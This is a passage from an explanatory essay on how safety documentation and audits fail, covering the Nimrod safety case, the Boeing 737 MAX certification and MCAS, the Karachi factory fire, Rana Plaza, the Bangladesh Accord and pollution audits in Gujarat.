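According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. He also said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a fundamental design flaw.

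The safety case method identified the right hazard, H73, but nobody did the analysis that its entry called for, and a later reader changed its status from unknown to acceptable. This history suggests a slightly different failure from the one Haddon-Cave described, which was that the safety case missed the key dangers. A careful reader of the reports could have noticed the missing analysis without inspecting an aircraft.

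### Why nobody read the reports

Nobody involved seems to have expected to find much wrong. The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, and Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that it was "safe anyway", which turned the safety case into a tick-box exercise. A long flying record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, especially in an ageing aircraft fitted with new equipment.

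The ministry was also short of money and attention. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the Review's chapter on the organisation, describes how the ministry set its logistics branch a target of cutting output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005–06, while wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the fleet. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that officers who wanted to get ahead had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 it was their budgets. Such officers closely resemble the employee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, who puts her effort into the task her employer can measure.

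In the same period the ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and allowed full airworthiness audits and its Inspectorate of Flight Safety to lapse. It began to require a document about each of its aircraft at about the time it lost several of the people and procedures that had examined them.

A review team from that inspectorate had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people and serviceable aircraft for its workload. The warnings were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The safety case did look like substantive evidence, with its numbered hazards and formal categories, and the ministry accepted it almost without question.

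Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, notes that the Review did little to justify counting the adoption of business principles among the organisational causes. Budget cuts also can't explain why BAE Systems kept quiet about its unfinished work. Not knowing how to check doesn't explain the failure either, because the technique existed and the analysts had already identified the hazard.

### Twelve shortcomings

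Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod was not an isolated case and listed twelve shortcomings in military safety cases generally. The first was length. Safety cases were long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, often because consultants had to justify their invoices and a thick report had what he called a "thud factor". Their language was obscure. They also gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. This makes length dangerous, because a busy officer reading a log that gives a trip hazard as much space as a fuel fire can't tell which one needs his limited time.

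According to the complaints, project teams routinely had safety cases written by consultants who knew little about operating or maintaining the equipment and might never have seen it. Crews and mechanics had too little say, and the cost was out of proportion to the risk. Many safety cases existed only to comply with a rule and followed a mechanical format, and in some consultancies secretaries had prepared them.

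For older aircraft, safety case writers also tended to search through decades of design papers, which Haddon-Cave compared to archaeology, and to describe each aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and age. They set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe, so the conclusion was largely settled before they began.

People put finished safety cases on a shelf or in a database that front-line staff couldn't easily open, and rarely updated them. Auditors didn't correct this because they tended to examine how a team had produced its safety case, not whether the argument was sound. Such an audit could have confirmed that the Nimrod had a hazard log, an independent adviser and a signed report.

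Much smaller organisations can have the same problem. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, the bacteriologist Hugh Pennington compared the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat had caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The plan contained false statements about quality awards and claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed. It also left out the handling of bought-in products, where the errors that caused the outbreak occurred. The inspectors who visited the butcher noticed none of this, although they could have caught the cooling claim by using a thermometer or considering whether it was plausible.

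### The railways had heard it before

Much of this criticism had been public for years. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led an inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. The inquiry began to report in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started. Railway companies also had to write safety cases, and Haddon-Cave describes in his speech the evidence Cullen heard about them.

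Cullen himself thought safety cases were becoming bureaucratic. He suggested that they describe a company's methods and list where to find the details, without reproducing them all. An assistant chief inspector of railways testified that using outside consultants was "completely ineffective". Other witnesses said companies wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations. Several senior executives had been surprised by how much their employees could contribute.

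Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and did not check what was happening in practice. He put this down partly to a lack of skill and partly to a belief that an audit only had to check whether a company was complying with its accepted safety case. As a result, auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. That question matters most when a company follows its procedures but the procedures are wrong, which is the means–ends gap that Bromley and Powell described.

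Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, published a similar list in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). He named seven traps:

- The "apologetic" safety case explains away a flaw because redesigning the system would cost too much.
- In the document-centric view, the aim is to produce a document, when it should be to produce a convincing argument. Kelly considered this the biggest trap.
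- An approximation to the truth smooths over awkward details. For example, a diagram may state that engineers have dealt with every known hazard, while the hazard log is much less clear.
- A prescriptive safety case has become routine, a parade of detail that doesn't add up to an argument.
- Shelf-ware is a safety case that nobody opens again.
- An imbalance of skills arises when a project has people who can build the argument but too few who can attack it.
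- The illusion of pictures is the confidence that people get from complex, colourful diagrams.

The diagrams Kelly meant included Goal Structuring Notation, a method he helped develop. The author puts a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top of a chart, breaks it into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. This can expose a missing step. But the chart starts from the conclusion the author wants, and Haddon-Cave had seen charts several yards long, which hardly anyone would check branch by branch.

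Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised the ministry's engineers to argue that they had controlled the risks rather than that the system was safe. They also warned against writing the safety case that an old aircraft's designers should have written decades earlier. They recommended starting instead with how crews currently used the aircraft and which hazards still needed action.

### Shorter "risk cases"

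Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" for analysing and reducing risk. His findings give this view some support, since the analysts had identified H73 and proper work on it would probably have saved the aircraft. The findings also show how much the method depends on the people using it. Nuclear and rail companies rely on safety cases too, and some AI developers have begun to write them.

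He proposed replacing the ministry's safety cases with "risk cases" that would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The armed forces and their regulator would write them, rather than industry, and the people who flew and maintained an aircraft would have a major role. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise risk case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.

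In December 2009 ministers accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and he welcomed their plan. They accepted 62 in full and 18 only in principle, according to slides from the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the independent regulator they set up in April 2010 in response to the Review. One of the four they rejected was his proposal to rename the safety case a "risk case". He thought the name "safety case" encouraged authors to assume the safety they were supposed to examine. He may have been right, but a team that signs off reports without reading them would probably do so whatever the reports were called.

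A change in who owns the documents may have mattered more. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case. Ministers agreed in principle, but had the regulator check the first safety case and then audit it throughout the aircraft's life. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, from a 2012 review by the outside experts on the MAA External Audit Panel, confirms that the regulator did not own the safety cases and that the front-line commands managed them. A good argument for this arrangement is that a regulator who owns a document is in a poor position to criticise it.

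### Did the paperwork shrink?

At first the ministry spent more on the Nimrod's own paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second safety case at over £3 million, more than seven times the cost of the first.

The military's aviation rules improved when the new authority rewrote them as one set. In 2012 the duty holders, the senior officers responsible for each fleet, told the panel that the rules were more concise and easier to find. But they described a "bow wave" of work when the rules first arrived. The authority itself had 250 staff by 2014 (Atherton, 2014).

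The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) reported that people felt the authority's audits had become less of a burden since its early days, and that making named duty holders responsible for safety had worked well. But some found their own assurance work was becoming unmanageable, because they felt they had to audit everyone they dealt with. Duty holders with several types of aircraft had so many of these checks that they sometimes struggled to do their main job of command. The panel recommended reviewing whether this assurance work was worth the effort.

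Some people also told the panel that the authority's audits treated completing the process as the goal. Others were happy for the authority to audit only the military's internal auditors, but many wanted it to keep sampling real safety problems itself. The panel pointed to the Buncefield oil depot, where the operators had accredited systems and outside audits but did not know whether staff were following the procedures. It suggested that the authority try unannounced audits. These findings are impressions from five days of interviews and document reviews, plus the first day of one audit, so they can't show how much shorter any safety case became.

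The panel's clearest evidence that records could still fail to reflect an aircraft's condition came from the RAF's Sentry radar planes. Aerossurance notes that the RAF grounded the fleet in November 2016, after a routine inspection found serious wiring problems. When the panel visited the following June, the authority's staff knew about the Sentry's problems and were working on them, but its safety database still showed none. The authority had also temporarily suspended its oversight of 32 organisations that managed airworthiness and 27 that did maintenance, apparently because it lacked staff. It was receiving about 13,000 safety reports a year, more than its analysts had time to study properly.

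The Ministry of Defence still calls the document a safety case. In 2026 its published procedure for writing one had at least 22 headings, including one on what to do if the conclusion is that the system is not safe enough.

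## Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Nimrod's approvers, who signed off reports they had barely read, the people who approved the Boeing 737 MAX mostly followed their procedures. Airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

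In February 2021 the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published an audit of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. The auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

### Boeing staff with FAA authority

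A new airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The FAA is responsible for all of them, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work and grant many of the approvals on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a guide written for Congress, traces the practice back to the 1920s. Since 2005 the FAA has been able to authorise a whole unit within a company to do this work. Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they legally represent the FAA when they act for the agency.

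The FAA delegates because it has too few people to examine everything. Its certification service had about 1,350 staff in 2021 and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. Boeing's unit alone had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Boeing's engineers also know the design better than any outsider could. The FAA argues that company staff can handle routine, well-understood tasks while its own specialists concentrate on whatever is new or critical to safety, but this depends on somebody telling the specialists what is new.

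The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by Democratic staff who had interviewed seven whistleblowers, describes how the FAA moved under this arrangement from directly supervising the engineering work of individual company representatives towards "systems oversight" of the unit as a whole. Power described the same shift among auditors.

The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and it delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the system safety documents that dealt with MCAS, then delegated those too. According to Elias, the FAA gave Boeing the certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, in September 2016. Boeing had redesigned MCAS six months earlier.

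### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how its nose pitched up in some conditions. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected for this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, an extreme manoeuvre. In March 2016, after test flights had begun, the company extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. MCAS could now act in normal flight conditions and push the nose down harder.

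MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that vane wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could trim it back up with a switch, but MCAS reset when they released the switch and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling back on the column, which moves the elevator.

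Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a fault within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would travel about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily overcome. Boeing also judged that several false activations were no worse than one, because it expected the crew to return the aircraft to trim after each.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it could find no studies to support the four-second reaction time. The figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know in advance which fault to expect. Three of the four seconds dated back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react even to abnormal events they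 were expecting.

This untested assumption about pilots let Boeing give MCAS a less critical safety rating and avoid more complex assessments, according to an earlier inspector general's inquiry reported by Insurance Journal (2020). AIN (2020), an aviation news service, adds that Boeing's engineers let MCAS depend on a single sensor because their analysis had not rated the risk as catastrophic.

The team also questioned how Boeing calculated the probability of a false activation. Boeing rated such an event "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, so it had to show a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of a system fault by one in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range at the time. With that factor included, the chance of a system fault could be as high as one in 10,000. The team thought the factor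 belonged to a method for choosing test flights and said that using it here was not standard industry practice.

### The assessment stopped at Revision C

Boeing's engineers analysed the possible failures of MCAS using Revision C of its software requirements, which covered only high speeds. During flight tests the company added low-speed values in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment therefore needed no update.

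A second analysis, of combined failures, had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered how MCAS would respond to a false reading from a single sensor. Such a reading set off MCAS on both of the flights that crashed.

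The documents the FAA received were often revisions of papers for the previous 737, with the description of MCAS scattered among them. Boeing sent its formal safety assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year project. By then the design was too far along for the FAA to influence it. FAA managers told the inspector general that such timing wasn't unusual.

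FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had extended MCAS, but the agency's key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need did not (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). The FAA agreed to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and the official who approved the removal later said that nobody had mentioned the changes to MCAS.

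FAA engineers first looked at MCAS in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. They concluded that Boeing's safety assessment did not explain MCAS well enough for an independent reviewer to fully understand how it worked or how it might interact with other systems. Boeing had also changed MCAS since the assessment, so even a careful reader would have been studying an outdated version of the system, whereas careful reading could have exposed the gap in the Nimrod reports.

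### A process that depended on Boeing's word

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general's explanation of how the FAA and Boeing could both follow the process and still miss the significance of MCAS. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one of them, so the FAA did not focus on it. An auditor who compared the certification file with the procedure might well have passed it, which makes this a case of Bromley and Powell's means–ends decoupling.

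The finding doesn't clear Boeing. The inspector general's earlier inquiry found that the company never submitted documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 change. The Justice Department charged Boeing with deceiving the regulator about MCAS. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation to airlines and victims' families, under a deal that deferred prosecution. The certification process gave the FAA no dependable way to discover a change that the applicant played down, so it offered little protection whether the company was mistaken or hiding something.

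The FAA could also have checked. The international team believed that the agency's technical staff would probably have opened a formal issue paper if they had known the details. The FAA uses these papers to settle how an applicant will prove that an unusual feature is safe. Working through one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

In a 2016 survey of Boeing's unit, almost 40% of the members who replied said they had encountered what they perceived as undue pressure. Seven internal audits that Boeing completed in 2018 and 2019 did little to expose the problem. They found no violations of the FAA's rules on undue pressure and judged that the company had communicated its procedures for reporting concerns well. Yet one audit noted that staff felt poorly protected from managers outside the unit, and another that staff doubted a report made through the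 required channel would end satisfactorily.

As an immediate remedy after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines on 7 November 2018 to add a procedure to the manual for pilots facing repeated nose-down commands. Later that month its analysts estimated that without a software fix the design would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. They judged that the new procedure would contain the risk until July 2019, but the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March that year.

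### One change at a time

Christopher Hart, a former head of America's accident investigation board, led the international team of 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The team paid particular attention to the changed-product rule, which lets a manufacturer update an approved design without having the whole aircraft assessed again. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and had approved every later version as an amendment. Under the rule, Boeing had to show that the parts it changed, and any parts those changes affected, met the applicable standards.

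The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked well for discrete changes. But it did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems interact, or how people respond to them. For example, Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack vane since the previous model, and MCAS had no effect on it, so the vane fell outside the review even though it had a large effect on MCAS. The team proposed that reviewers also examine whatever affects a change.

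In his covering letter, Hart wrote that an aircraft that meets every rule may still be unsafe, because no set of rules can anticipate every way complex systems might interact. Some Boeing engineers had described their work to the team as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating what the requirements were for. The team also thought the number of small details in the process left people less opportunity to consider the whole aircraft.

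Some of the team's recommendations would add documents. It wanted the FAA to receive analyses that Boeing had kept internal, and companies to keep records of what they agreed with regulators. But it also asked the FAA to reject descriptions of a function that were spread over several documents, and to make delegation less cumbersome. Members of Boeing's unit who had a concern first had to try to resolve it inside the unit. They could contact the FAA directly only on technical questions about how to show compliance, and then had to file a summary of the conversation. An engineer with a half-formed worry would probably hesitate to start this process.

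### In defence of delegation

The same team observed that most aviation authorities delegate, and that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and supervises properly. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary reached a similar view in January 2020, calling delegation appropriate and effective. It argued that treating the MAX as an entirely new design would not have brought more scrutiny or made the aircraft safer.

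The safety record is the best evidence that defenders of delegated certification have. In his letter, Hart put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and counted one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. Flying has been very safe under regulators who delegate heavily, which counts strongly against the idea that delegated certification is merely for show. The record is weaker evidence about how well delegation handles unfamiliar software in an old design, because that situation is much less common.

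Most of the disagreement is about what counts as proper supervision. The FAA's Boeing office had two technical staff for each of the company's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new to the work. The international team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer. The inspector general found that Boeing's unit lacked adequate independence, a weakness it shares with auditors who are chosen and paid by the company they audit.

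### Sixty thousand hours

Before the MAX could fly again, the FAA handled every approval of the MCAS redesign itself, which it had not done when MCAS was first certified. The FAA (2020) reported spending more than 60,000 staff hours on the work, including about 50 hours of its own flight or simulator tests. Its staff also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing.

Boeing rewrote the MCAS software to compare both sensors. MCAS could now act only once each time they showed the nose too high, and it had to stop while the pilots still had enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The FAA and Boeing also analysed MCAS as a whole, as the international team had wanted, and this analysis revealed a fault that had played no part in the crashes. The flight control computers could fail in a way that was extremely unlikely but that pilots would have had to counter quickly. Boeing added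 a monitor to detect such a failure and stop the false commands.

These hours also show why regulators delegate. Splitting them among the 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office would give each engineer 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work, on one part of one aircraft.

Direct testing can also go wrong. In December 2020, majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If pilots know what is coming, a test has much the same flaw as the four-second assumption, whoever runs it.

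### What Congress required

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions mainly require more documents. Companies with delegated authority must keep records of their unit members' qualifications, with sample signatures. Large manufacturers must adopt a code of ethics and a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks across the company. They must also send the FAA summaries of employees' safety reports at least twice a year.

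Other provisions bring the regulator closer to the engineering. The FAA must approve each new member of a unit and assign its own safety advisers to the units at large manufacturers. It must check repeatedly during a project whether a system is new or unusual. It may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will behave. That review would have covered the four-second assumption. Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists. The Act also requires the FAA to audit each unit, though only once every seven years.

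One new paperwork requirement might have helped a great deal. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any handling problem that it needs software to correct, and must keep that information up to date. Failing to disclose safety-critical information can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. To write an honest disclosure, an engineer has to find out what the software currently does. She could still get it wrong, but the FAA would at least know that there was something to examine.

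The agency was slow to carry out parts of the law. It missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Congress had also ordered an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation at manufacturers of large airliners, and the panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. Boeing's written safety procedures matched the international and American frameworks, but the panel found them complex and constantly changing, which confused employees. It also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to make interference harder, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against the unit's members. An auditor who only compared Boeing's documents with the frameworks would have missed most of these problems.

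### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, weeks before the panel reported, a door-sized plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The plug fills the opening for an emergency exit that the airline doesn't need. Everyone on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal, as required.

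The missing document did real harm in this case, because inspectors would have learned from it that somebody had disturbed the plug and that they needed to check it. Without it, nobody at the factory had a formal reason to look before other workers covered the area with cabin panels. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight in following the removal procedure. They also faulted the FAA, whose surveillance and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with that procedure.

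The accident also counts against the obvious remedy of having the regulator inspect every aircraft itself. In 2019 the FAA withdrew Boeing's power to declare new MAX aircraft safe and promised to review each one in person, so the agency itself had issued the airworthiness certificate for the Alaska aircraft. An inspector at the end of the production line can examine a great deal, but cannot see bolts behind a finished cabin wall. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) lists Boeing's loss of that power among the consequences of the accident, but for the MAX the loss came first.

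The FAA then audited Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, and found multiple apparent failures to meet quality-control requirements. It put more inspectors on the factory floor. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off before the accident, focusing too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspection. The FAA later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

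The FAA also capped production of the MAX, and the limit was still 38 aircraft a month in September 2025, according to Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing’s self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025). If the regulator raises the cap only when quality is good, managers who want to build more aircraft have a reason to care about defects, even though the cap itself involves no records or inspections.

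### Handing back the last signature

FAA officials had already tried to return the power to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing in August 2023, five months before the door-plug accident. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria. For Boeing's 787, they had relied on only three inspections.

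The FAA was more careful in its second attempt at delegation. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue them for all new aircraft of both types. It said its production quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

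Alternating the weeks was sensible because it compared aircraft from the same factory over the same period. But the announcement gave no counts of defects, and Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs. Similar results could mean that Boeing's inspectors were as good as the FAA's, or that both missed the same defects. In a stronger test, FAA inspectors would have re-examined, without warning, a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing had just passed.

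The change may nevertheless lead to more direct examination. The FAA says its inspectors will spend more time looking for problems earlier in manufacturing, when they can still see parts such as the door-plug bolts. Whether they find more faults will depend on how many inspectors the agency moves to this earlier stage.

The design rules have changed more slowly. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, the FAA proposed in June 2026 to write its most frequent exemptions and special conditions into the general standards, so that fewer projects would need individually negotiated paperwork. This could free engineers to work on unfamiliar designs, although they would still have to identify them. That month, the inspector general still listed two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training and procedures to keep fuller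 written records, and the other is for the FAA to update the changed-product rule.

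## Factory inspections in Pakistan, Bangladesh and India

An inspector can test a garment factory's emergency exit by pushing it, whereas an inspector at the end of Boeing's production line can't see bolts behind a cabin wall. On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a Karachi factory that made jeans for export. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate for meeting an international standard on working conditions. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows, according to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer.

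The standard, SA8000, covers nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that two inspectors had visited the factory on behalf of Social Accountability International, the New York non-profit behind the standard. Several organisations stood between the inspectors and the non-profit. RINA, a certification company in Genoa, issued the certificate on 20 August, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012), and a separate agency oversaw certifiers such as RINA. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, says a RINA subcontractor carried out the audit.

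*Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reports that SA8000 certificates follow an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. But the inspectors also went inside the factory, where they could have seen any bars on the windows and tried the exits to check whether they were locked. Even a check of documents might have revealed a problem, because the factory was not legally registered, according to *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (Clean Clothes Campaign, 2012).

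RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when its auditors assessed it, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show substantially different conditions. A man who had worked there for five years partly supports this account. He told Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors visited. The auditors may therefore have accurately recorded what they saw on a day the managers had prepared for. The barred windows are harder to explain this way, unless the owners fitted the bars in those two months.

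The factory had passed other audits too. Its main customer, the German retailer KiK, said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith. After the fire, the owners' lawyer cited the SA8000 certificate in their defence. Campaigners quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) argue that the certificate had left the owners and KiK with no incentive to make the factory safer.

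In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of arson, which may explain how the fire started but not why so many people couldn't get out.

### An audit that left out the building

On 24 April 2013, seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. The eight-storey building housed five garment factories. According to OECD Watch, the Indian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of them, Phantom Apparel, in June 2012.

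This was a "social audit", which examines working conditions. TÜV Rheinland later said that nobody had asked it to inspect the building's structure, yet its report described the construction quality as good. *More for show than safety*, published by ECCHR, a human rights group that criticised the audit, asks why the report mentioned construction at all if structural safety was outside the auditors' task. Buyers had no way to know that the rating was not based on an engineer's assessment, and would have been better off if the report had left it out.

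Survivors and human rights groups took the company to a German government office that hears complaints about multinational companies. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), they alleged that the auditors had also missed child labour and violations of workers' freedom of association. Both subjects were within the scope of a social audit.

An untrained visitor could have found the main hazards at Ali Enterprises, but judging whether Rana Plaza would stand required a structural engineer. Methods for assessing the building existed, so the failure lay in what the buyers commissioned. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* argues that decisions about an audit's scope often look like technical details of its design. It also observes that buyers enforce price, volume, delivery date and product quality by contract, but treat their codes of conduct as separate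 from the contract.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Later in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement. Under the Accord, engineers inspect each factory and list its hazards in a corrective action plan. The factory reports when it has fixed a fault, and the engineers then check the repair. Anyone can look up each factory's inspection reports and repair rate online.

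By 2017 the programme covered more than 1,600 factories, which had completed 80% of the repairs, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. 94.8% of these factories had removed lockable exits, the hazard that survivors described in Karachi.

In June 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's inspections and staff in Bangladesh. The Daily Star reported that unions complained that the council, unlike the Accord, was not legally binding and could not compel factory owners to make repairs. The brands still have binding obligations to the unions, now under a successor to the Accord, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement.

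The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories as of 30 June 2026. Factories had reported 88% of the hazards as fixed, and the council's engineers had verified fixes for 81%. The engineers found almost two-fifths of the hazards on follow-up visits. Some of these were probably new and others overlooked the first time, and a certificate based only on the first visit would not have covered them.

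The gap between what factories report and what engineers have confirmed is much wider for boilers. Factories had reported fixing 73% of 23,871 boiler faults, but the engineers had verified only 13%. This is partly because regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025. The council was stricter about the 641 boilers with critical faults. It had verified repairs to 51% of them, and the other 49% were shut down, some permanently.

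Direct inspections can still miss hazards outside their scope. The Accord's inspections originally excluded boilers, just as TÜV Rheinland's scope excluded the structure of Rana Plaza. The Accord started a pilot to include boilers after an explosion at the Multifabs factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*.

The average repair rate also does not show how many factories have unfinished repairs. By November 2025, only 655 of 1,881 factories had fixed everything found at their first inspection. RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of installing fire alarms and suppression systems. The factory database on the website of International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* includes a factory with 2,500 workers and a repair rate of zero. Publishing that entry suggests that the programme is not run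 only to reassure customers.

These figures don't measure how many lives the Accord has saved, because there was no comparison group and Bangladesh was changing in other ways at the same time. But unlike the Karachi certificate, the repair rates show that engineers inspected the actual hazards and that most of those hazards are gone.

The agreement had 248 signatory brands in September 2026 but was due to expire on 31 December. The parties were preparing to negotiate a renewal, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026).

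Pakistan has had its own Accord since January 2023, and it should run until the end of 2029. Its inspectors have found more than 40,000 hazards in about 450 factories, or roughly 90 per factory, according to Textalks' *Pakistan accord marks 14 years since Baldia fire* (2026). KiK's auditors, by contrast, had ended with no fire safety findings at Ali Enterprises. This gives some reason to doubt the earlier audits, although the two counts cover different hazards and factories.

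### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Accord changed who inspected factories, what they inspected and who saw the results, so its record can't show how much an auditor's incentives matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) comes much closer to showing this. It reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some auditors were assigned and paid.

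Gujarat's audit scheme began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped fund the research. The state's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases.

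The scheme had many safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with suitable degrees, had to renew its certification every two years, and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

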